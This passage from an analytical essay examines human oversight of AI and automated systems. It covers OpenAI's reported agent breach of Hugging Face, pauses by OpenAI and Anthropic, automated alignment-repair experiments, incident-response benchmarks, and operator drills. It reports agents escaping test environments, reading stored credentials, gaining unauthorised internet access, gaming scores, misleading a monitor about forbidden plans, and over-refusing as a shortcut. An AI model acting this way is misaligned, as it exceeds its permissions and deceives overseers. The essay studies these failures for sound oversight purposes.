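OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors check the reasoning a model writes as it works, and OpenAI had them before July but did not run them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had since improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they should be good at detecting it. Staff did receive an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but decided that it was no reason to stop.

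### What critics found missing

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which is a fair reading of the company's own dates. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticised the monitoring that left OpenAI unaware of the intrusion for a week. She also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report had less technical detail than Hugging Face's.

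The more serious gap for judging the human response is that OpenAI's report contains none of the employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The report records that on-call staff advised against stopping the test, but not what they believed was happening, whom they told or what they expected to lose by stopping it. Without this, readers cannot tell whether the staff lacked knowledge, authority or time. OpenAI said only that the team in late May had observed the activity. Mowshowitz goes further than this evidence when he writes that the team decided not to halt work or tell their superiors, since somebody may have reported the activity without getting an answer.

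The outside review does not fill this gap. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the points when people had decisions to make, which were the sighting in May, the alert in June, the outage and the response that began on 19 July.

OpenAI may have had legal reasons to say little about individual decisions. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Legal caution would make the omission understandable, but engineers elsewhere would learn more from the reasoning behind those decisions than from another timeline.

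### New rules about who can stop a test

OpenAI already had a plan for AI safety incidents. In August it promised to centralise its response and add rules for model misbehaviour, which doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of security or safety. The new rules are meant to set out which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who may pause an activity or approve its restart. If the rules work, a team that sees what the May team saw will no longer have to decide for itself whether to tell anyone else.

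For the most serious alerts, the company now also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to justify continuing the test on 27 June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it.

Such a rule might have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. Staff would probably have prevented this access if they had paused the tests within half an hour. Bainbridge warned that someone has to notice when an alarm stops working, and the agents had gained a possible means of interfering with this one, although OpenAI has not reported that they used it.

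A response within half an hour should often be fast enough, since the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling several groups of them. In Bainbridge's terms, this is a process that can wait while a person works out what is happening, provided that somebody is looking. OpenAI's eventual aim is still for severe alerts to stop the activity automatically. In the meantime, it is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

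### Was it easy to stop?

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For OpenAI in July, stopping a test was cheap but not simple, because the company had no central tool for finding and halting every test of a given kind. It began to build one only after the incident. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype and its relatives, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down one more version of the model that was still in light use. Anthropic's engineers had the same difficulty in 2025, when they undid a bad update but missed some of the models that had received it.

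Stopping tests only helps if conditions have changed by the time testing resumes. OpenAI stopped its tests in early July, when the service was down, and restarted them once the service worked again. The service's recovery was a poor measure of whether the agents would behave.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI also took the much larger step of pausing some of its model training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs had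 given more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. It also stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each piece of work resume only after a separate assessment.

OpenAI reported that its response brought significant costs and delays to its research, and the new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The stop seems to have delayed safety research too, since the company gave that work priority in the move to more secure environments. Researchers generally have to run a model to find out why it misbehaves, so a complete stop can delay the diagnosis that would make a restart safe.

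The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models almost at once, even though the model had done much less than the agents of June and July. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

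OpenAI prepared this restart more carefully than the one in July. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment, and they found previously unknown flaws, which staff fixed before training resumed. OpenAI also removed the live internet connection that agents had repeatedly exploited. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an offline environment in which models practise on stored copies of web pages. A model in training may still try to look up an answer online, but it no longer has an approved connection to misuse.

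Some doubt remains about how safe the restart was. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to use or easy to spot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not checked the fixes.

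### Anthropic's delay without an incident

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because tests had revealed particular faults. No such faults prompted the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

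Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, and it will extend the delay if progress is too slow by January.

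Not releasing a model is about the simplest way for a company to stop it. Nobody has to find every running copy, and customers keep the models they already have. Engineers can also look for faults without the time pressure that Knight's staff were under. The drawback is commercial, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, puts the rise at about 7 per cent but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Anthropic had also told investors about the training delay in October, so the price may already have reflected that part of the news. The rise is therefore weak evidence that stopping cost Anthropic little.

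A stronger objection in the same post is that outsiders cannot check that the delay happened. They never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go on. The writer accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. But Anthropic had released updated versions of its leading models on 9 November, so the products that earned it money that season were already on sale.

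Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a rule that stopped them all would remove much of that risk. Whether a shutdown is cheap enough to meet Bainbridge's condition therefore depends partly on what competitors do.

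## When AI systems do the diagnosing and repairing

Engineers made most of the repairs described so far, but AI agents are beginning to do some of this work. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents built on Claude retrained small language models to reduce ten known faults, and their best methods scored higher than those of experienced researchers. Agents that maintain computer services have done less well, especially when several things break at once. As both kinds of agent improve, people will get less practice at repair, and a larger share of the failures that reach them will be ones the agents could not handle.

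### Ten faults that people already knew how to measure

An "alignment failure" is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want, such as lying. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such failures that a deployed model could plausibly show.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
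| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
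| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

They tested repairs on small, openly available models, choosing for each failure a model that had plenty of room to improve. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

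### How the agents proposed and tested repairs

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the earlier results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. An AI monitor rejected any method that trained on test questions or copied answers from Claude or a larger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started another round.

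In the best repair for deception, the agent tried to avoid side effects. The model it was repairing knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but would go along with a passage that said it was Sydney. Training the model to ignore added text would also have taught it to ignore legitimate requests, such as one for a particular format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model had to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one. Other examples rewarded it for following harmless formatting instructions.

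Few of the methods were very original. Of those for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers.

### How the researchers measured success

Each failure had three to five tests on which the agents tried to improve the model's score. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a repair had closed. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 has closed half of its gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes the root. A repair that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A repair that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest tests.

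Anthropic reported that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring repair also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations another AI model invented to provoke the fault.

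These results depended on people choosing good tests. When one team of agents worked with a single test for prompt injection, its best repair closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. Of two other tests of the same failure, the repair closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9 per cent on the other. The researchers, not the agents, had checked the tests, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand for each one they accepted.

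A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for breaking the rules. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and its count includes only the attempts it recognised.

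### Side effects that passed the check

Chen and colleagues checked every repair against three tests of other abilities: general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a repair only if the repaired model's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range that probably contains its true score, fell entirely below the original model's.

This rule allows large losses. If a model follows the instructions in 70 per cent of 200 prompts, the interval extends more than six points either way, so the score has to fall by about 13 points before the two intervals stop overlapping. A standard test of the difference between the scores would flag a fall of about nine points. The winning repairs for all ten failures made instruction-following worse, and five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. Several of those five would probably have failed the stricter test.

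The researchers acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged. Anthropic's public summary is less careful, describing the fixes as improving the target tests "without degrading capabilities". The abstract of another version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also uses the phrase "preserving general capability", while the more cautious version uses "largely preserving". None of the three tests measures the quality of health advice in conversation, so this check could easily have missed the damage that OpenAI's October update did to GPT-6 Luna.

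In the main experiment, a repair for one failure could worsen another without affecting the score. The researchers therefore gave agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in each of two larger models. The agents could do this without making one kind worse to improve another, but they were often drawn to the shortcut of making the model refuse more requests. On the smaller of the two models, the best repair that passed every check scored 21.6. The highest-scoring repair scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

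### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

Chen and colleagues collected 30 repair ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

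Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents, by contrast, tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and improved every test. A researcher who saw that result would normally adjust the method and try again. The highest of 150 scores is also probably due in part to luck.

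Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference between the agents and the researchers look larger than it was. It shows that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

The experiment is better evidence that agents can search cheaply. Using the model costs about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150. The 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as the 30 that did not, but all 60 drew on published research, so the agents depended on earlier human work.

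A further trial more closely resembled the repair of a commercial model. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic called the winning method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure presumably has to deal with many faults besides these ten.

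In every part of the experiment, people told the agents what was wrong. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process in April 2025, so an agent working from the existing tests would have had no reason to repair GPT-4o. Most of Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026 were in the software around the model, so retraining would have been the wrong fix.

### How well agents repair computer services

Other agents try to do the on-call engineer's job of finding and fixing such software faults. Researchers usually test them by deliberately causing failures in copies of online shops or similar applications.

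In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 such problems and added small, unrelated disturbances to mislead the agents. In one problem, a brief overload makes requests time out, and the application retries each one up to 30 times. These retries keep it overloaded after the original cause is gone, so an agent that looks only for a broken part will not find one. Agents did well on faults in the applications but much worse on some others, such as faults in the hardware or operating system. When a problem had several causes, they tended to stop at a partial explanation.

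*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tests diagnosis alone, using recorded faults. In about three cases out of ten, OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without having gathered the evidence to confirm it. An engineer asked to approve a repair based on such a diagnosis would need to finish the investigation first.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. About 60 faults arrived over an hour, with around six active at a time. The agent could read the alerts and act once every two minutes. The researchers removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and only repairs made before then counted.

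| Test | The agent's task | Best results | What would remain for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-OpsBench | Find the cause of a recorded fault | 78% correct on one application, 68% on another | Check the evidence and make the repair |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair one staged failure in a running system | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% repaired | Repair at least a fifth of the failures, often the less familiar ones |
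| SRE-Marathon | Keep a running system working while faults overlap | 49.1% located, 2.4% repaired | Make almost every repair |

The 2.4 per cent in SRE-Marathon came from a fixed set of rules that used no AI model. Some agents did harm, including one that left users with about 50 per cent more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened.

Two agents in this test faced the same kind of fault, a service set to run the wrong software package, which a rollback would fix. One rolled the service back about three minutes after the fault began. The other, Claude Code, also identified the right service, but it first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the system blocked, and its rollback came too late to take effect. By contrast, Cloudflare's staff in November 2025 took two hours to find the cause of their failure but then restored the old file quickly.

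The low scores on SRE-Marathon are a poor guide to what the best models could do when faults are less frequent. Those Cloudflare engineers would also have failed by its standards, and the test included no people for comparison. Its faults came much faster than in ordinary work, and it used fairly cheap models, with each run costing less than $8. One agent handled 16.7 per cent of faults from start to finish when a run had only five, but none in the full test.

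Companies are already selling such agents. Amazon and Microsoft introduced theirs in 2025, and the makers of two other products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout, used SREGym to prepare their releases. A high score on staged failures does not measure how often a product succeeds in a customer's system, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

### What happens to the people who remain

The closest measurement of skill after AI takes over part of a job comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Gan and Gan report that, in colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per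 cent afterwards.

This observational study didn't assign doctors or patients to groups at random, so it can't prove that AI caused the fall or that the doctors had lost skill. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may also have been busier, or put less effort into examinations without the aid they had come to expect. A stronger study would choose at random which doctors used AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

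In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment at Anthropic, programmers worked with a code library that was new to them. AI help affected how well they learned the library, and the effect depended on how they used the help. This matters because future engineers may never acquire a skill that their older colleagues are losing. But learning a library is different from checking a repair, and the experiment was too short to measure skill decay.

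People who supervise coding agents also seem to check less than they should. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Many agents also prompt users for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. These habits save time when the agent is right, but tests can miss bugs, including the one that discarded Claude Code's reasoning in 2026.

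### Does lost skill matter if AI repairs better?

An organisation that pays people to practise work an agent does better may be wasting its money. Agents can already find some faults that people miss, as Opus 4.7 did when Anthropic's engineers showed it the code behind that bug. Gan and Gan want organisations to preserve human skill, but they concede part of this argument. In their mathematical model, a better automatic checker reduces the lowest achievable combined cost of errors and training, even if the organisation then lets its staff's skills decline.

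This reasoning is weaker when the agent and the system it repairs can fail together. A repair agent running on Cloudflare's failing network, for example, could have lost its tools, as the staff lost some of theirs. If Anthropic's engineers had relied on the public version of Claude Code to diagnose its faults in spring 2026, they would have been using a tool that was losing track of its own reasoning.

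The failures left for people may also be too few and too difficult to keep them in practice. Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a year, and an agent learns to repair 78 of them. Each engineer's share drops from ten to about two. If the agent has weaknesses like those seen in SREGym, the remaining incidents will more often involve unusual faults or several causes at once. The operators Bainbridge described similarly had to do whatever the designer could not automate. But agents can gather logs and rule out causes before a person starts, so difficult incidents won't necessarily take engineers longer than they do now.

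People who have to approve an agent's repair may also struggle to check and understand it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment produced far more methods than anyone could rerun, so each method had to come with a short paper. The methods also grew more complicated over a run. More complicated methods seemed to score higher, but much of that link disappeared when the researchers compared methods from the same stage. A company might therefore lose little by choosing the simplest of several good repairs, which a person would have a better chance of understanding.

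*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an AI system could produce convincing safety research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving its developers confident in a model that was still unsafe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues accept the danger for research that is hard to judge, but argue that repair is safer to automate because its success is measured by fixed tests. Their argument is reasonable for a known fault with several good tests, but much less reassuring about unexpected side effects, because a repair can damage abilities that no test covers.

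### Testing the proposals to preserve human checking

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents that pause at important moments, with displays that help people understand what the agents are doing. They want employers to rotate staff, preserve their knowledge of the work, and train them to recognise fatigue.

A pause before an action that is hard to undo would be useful, provided pauses were rare enough that people kept reading what they were shown. A pause only gives people time to find out what they don't know. It could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when staff restarted the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but only if someone had used it to ask what the agents had been doing. Rotating staff may keep them alert, but someone who has just taken over a system does not yet know what it is doing.

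Gan and Gan propose that an organisation decide what share of a particular type of error its staff must be able to detect without the automatic checker, and test them regularly with the checker switched off. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but it does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

Their calculations show why promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough. In one example, staff lose 10 per cent of their ability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They need to start about 37 per cent above the required level to still meet it after three such losses. Unpractised staff can also catch more errors by being more suspicious. In another example, accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work, rather than 5 per cent, raises the share of errors they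 detect from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. That could be a sensible emergency measure, though they would have four times as many false alarms to investigate.

A standard like this would suit known errors, such as a dangerous change to a server's settings. It would be less useful for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery if nobody had thought to include it in the test. It also assumes the organisation knows the checker has failed. Staff who do well when they know the checker is off may still defer to it when it is on and wrong, so some tests should include checker mistakes that staff aren't warned about.

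Removing the AI tool would not solve the problem quickly. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that an organisation may still lack skilled staff and confidence in their judgement after it withdraws an AI system. He does not measure this, but it follows from the evidence on skill decay. Engineers may need months of practice to recover forgotten skills, even if the company can restore an earlier version of its software in minutes.

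Engineers could get some of that practice by diagnosing selected incidents before they see the agent's answer. This would also make their judgement more independent, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The delay would be too harmful during a network outage but would matter little for a fault that has already been lowering the quality of a model's answers for a week.

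## Organisations that rehearse rare failures

Engineers who diagnose real incidents get practice only at the faults that occur. Nuclear plants and some internet companies also stage failures, much as Bainbridge recommended for plants that hardly ever fail. The law requires American reactor operators to practise emergencies, while Google, Netflix and Facebook chose to disrupt their own services. When Facebook recovered from its outage of 4 October 2021, its engineers restarted the data centres smoothly and credited their drills, but they had never rehearsed losing the network that connects the data centres.

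### What reactor operators have to practise

US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, require a power-reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay on active duty. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning to active duty. These shifts keep operators familiar with the plant when it is running normally. They practise failures in a training programme that restarts at least every two years.

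The regulations list 27 events and operations for this programme. Operators rehearse 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. One of the 15 is a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction, which is the kind of failure that worried Bainbridge. Operators can use a simulator for whatever they don't do at the plant. A plant doesn't have to follow the list if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which enforces the rules, approves a programme the plant has designed by analysing the operators' job.

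Operators also take a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The NRC made a simulator part of every operating test in 1987, four years after Bainbridge's paper (Federal Register, 2001). Another rule in the eCFR requires companies to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences from the plant.

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) is guidance for inspectors on how demanding the yearly test should be. Each operator takes part in at least two simulated emergencies, which should each include at least five malfunctions, one of them after the crew has begun its emergency procedures. Operators also perform at least five shorter tasks, and in at least two of them the usual method doesn't work.

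Crews take the test in different weeks, so the first crews could tell later ones what to expect. The NRC therefore wants fewer than half of the events to repeat those of earlier weeks, and wants plants to keep people who have finished apart from those still waiting. These precautions address the weakness of familiar drills seen in the airline experiments. But crews still know that some fault will occur during a test.

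If more than a fifth of a nuclear plant's operators or crews fail their tests, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats this as a deficiency. A low failure rate is harder to interpret because the plant's own staff write and grade the tests, though inspectors check a sample. It could mean either that the crews are good or that the tests are easy. The tests also can't show how a crew would handle a fault that the trainers had not imagined. Inspectors partly make up for this by checking whether a plant changed its training after operators made serious mistakes at work.

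### Rare tasks that operators can prepare for

The nuclear industry calls rare, planned tasks "infrequently performed tests or evolutions", where an evolution is an operation such as starting up or shutting down a reactor. Workers may prepare by rehearsing on a simulator and reviewing the procedure in a classroom, and supervisors often meet with them just before the task to confirm who does what (Lochbaum, 2016, *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*). An exam question for operators, *Special Test or Evolution Screening*, mentions a coordinator who decides whether a task needs special management controls.

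Rolling back a model after weeks of complaints is more like one of these tasks than a sudden loss of coolant, because the engineers know what they are about to do and can usually take an hour to prepare.

Preparation can still fail if it covers only what should happen. In 2011 a group of workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had to lower the reactor's power and test some valves, which they had not done for many months. They rehearsed several times on the simulator, and a second person was assigned to check each hands-on task. During the real test, someone turned three switches the wrong way. Further mistakes followed, and power rose uncontrollably by nearly 8 per cent. Nobody had made a mistake in the rehearsals, so the checkers had never practised catching one. Lochbaum suggests that instructors should have had workers reach for the wrong switch on purpose.

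At Hope Creek in New Jersey in 2003, the briefing for a slow reactor shutdown didn't cover what to do if something went wrong. A valve then opened unexpectedly and let cool water into the reactor, whose power roughly doubled in about 25 seconds. The written procedure required the operators to shut the reactor down at once by pressing two buttons. They didn't know this, so they waited for the surge to pass and carried on with the slow shutdown.

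Lochbaum, who wrote for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, chose these cases because the preparations had failed. He still believes such preparations have reduced mistakes, though he acknowledges that nobody can count the mistakes they prevented.

### How internet companies cause failures on purpose

Netflix's engineers change their software and settings hundreds of times a day, so they can't rely on a simulator that copies a fixed design. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how they experiment on the live service instead. They first measure normal behaviour, usually as the number of videos people start each second. They then predict that a particular failure won't change this measure, cause the failure for a small group of users, and compare that group with another they leave alone.

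For example, engineers might disable the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. Videos should then start from the beginning. If fewer people in the affected group start videos, the engineers have found a weakness. They may end an experiment early if more detailed measurements suggest trouble, even if viewers have noticed nothing.

Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines. It runs only during office hours, when engineers are available to respond. Once a month, staff act as if a whole region of Amazon's cloud had failed and send its users elsewhere.

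These experiments mainly improve software. Because of Chaos Monkey, Netflix's engineers now design every service to survive the loss of a machine, so people should rarely have to intervene when one is lost. *ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to automate the experiments. Automation could find more weaknesses while giving engineers even less practice.

Google's yearly Disaster Recovery Testing exercise (DiRT) tests people as well. It began in 2006 with role-playing, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, and *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how it grew. Technical staff design the larger tests and review the rest, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. Coordinators make sure that tests don't interfere with one another. Experts in a command centre watch everything and step in if a test gets out of control. Google also bars some key staff from helping, to find out whether the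 others can manage without them.

In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the main campus. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the exercise also disrupted the system for redirecting them. Losing the data centre broke the login systems too, and locked most teams out of their computers. In another test, staff at a data centre on backup power needed diesel and didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

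Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise more than 100 people did, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. This is a clear case of people doing better after a drill, although finding a document is much easier than diagnosing a fault.

### The outage that Facebook had not rehearsed

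Facebook had run large drills for years before its 2021 outage. In 2014 it switched off a whole region for a day, according to *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (Data Center Knowledge, 2014). *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, reports that by 2018 Facebook was moving traffic away from a data centre several times a week as a test. Every quarter Facebook also ran a stricter "storm" test that isolated a data centre completely. The first traffic tests took more than ten hours, but Facebook could later move all user traffic away from a data centre in less than 40 minutes. Much of this improvement came from better software, so it doesn't show how much the engineers had learned.

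Veeraraghavan and colleagues stated that this method assumes a disaster would affect only a fraction of Facebook's infrastructure. This assumption is reasonable for a hurricane, and Facebook also released software changes in stages by location. If one data centre fails, engineers can send its users to the others.

On 4 October 2021, that assumption failed. During routine maintenance, Facebook ran a command meant to check the capacity of its backbone, the network joining its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A tool that should have blocked it had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which browsers use to find its websites, could no longer reach the data centres. The servers were programmed to withdraw from the internet when that happened, so nobody outside could find Facebook. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*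 (Richard, 2022).

Facebook (2021) reported the next day that losing the network had broken many of the tools its engineers normally used to investigate outages, and that their backup route into the data centres had also failed. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Google had found a similar weakness in its earthquake exercise, when staff lost the systems they needed to respond. Cloudflare's staff also had trouble reaching their tools during its outages.

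The drills helped once the backbone was working again. Each data centre was using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of all traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers knew from the storm drills how to increase the load gradually, and the services came back without another system-wide failure. Facebook acknowledged that it had never run a drill that took the whole backbone offline.

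This is the company's own judgement, and it didn't publish how long each stage of the recovery took. But the explanation is credible because the company credits the drills with only one part of the recovery. The engineers had practised restarting data centres many times, and could use that skill even though the cause was new. They had apparently not practised getting into the buildings without the network, though many different faults could have made that necessary.

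### Newer exercises at Meta and other AI companies

Meta, formerly Facebook, has since made its exercises more realistic. *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to whole regions without preparation just before the test. Staff respond only after a delay typical of a real incident. Meta first cut power to regions not yet in use and copies of live ones, then to small live regions, and finally to large ones that run AI workloads.

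Early on, a signal telling services to shut down also shut down the software coordinating the shutdown. Meta changed that software so it could ignore the signal. It also built a recovery kit for cases where services can't start because each is waiting for another. These exercises prepare staff for losing the machines that run a model, but not for deciding whether a model is misbehaving and should be withdrawn. They also don't cover the loss of the whole backbone, only of one region.

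OpenAI's new rules state who may pause an activity and how quickly, but they don't show whether staff can meet the deadline. The attacks that AI agents staged on its rebuilt training environment tested the barriers, but not how people would respond if the barriers failed.

The postmortems from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention rollback drills, but the companies may still hold them, since the postmortems explain particular incidents. Cloudflare's exercise with more than 200 staff in April 2026 is a better example of a rehearsed response, though it concerned emergency access to a network rather than an AI model.

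### Three objections to drills

A trainer can't stage a fault that nobody has thought of, but can stage one that is new to the trainees. Bainbridge suggested using simulators for rare events of this kind. She thought that training operators to recognise a list of faults would not prepare them for unknown ones or teach them how to choose a remedy, so she preferred teaching general strategies.

For engineers, that could mean comparing a healthy server with a faulty one, which might have helped at Knight, or asking what evidence would prove their first explanation wrong. Different faults can also have the same consequences, so a team that has practised working without its usual login system or its most experienced member can benefit when a fault it didn't foresee makes either unavailable.

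A drill that people expect may not prepare them for a surprise. Trainers can vary the fault, withhold the date and include sessions where nothing is wrong. In one exercise, Google took down several groups of servers and some offices without notice. Companies can't keep a risky test secret from everyone, because managers have to approve it and someone has to be ready to stop it. People who see too many staged alerts may come to doubt real ones, so unannounced drills should probably be occasional.

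The third objection, that exercises on live systems can harm users, is well founded. Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost it revenue, and they occupy hundreds of staff for several days. Google reduces the danger by exempting services it already knows would fail, since breaking them would teach it nothing new. Companies can also test a separate copy of the service, but the copy may differ from the real one in a way that affects the result. Many companies seem reluctant to test live systems, perhaps because they fear outages. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of testing that deliberately causes failures, found surprisingly few sources that covered experiments on live systems.

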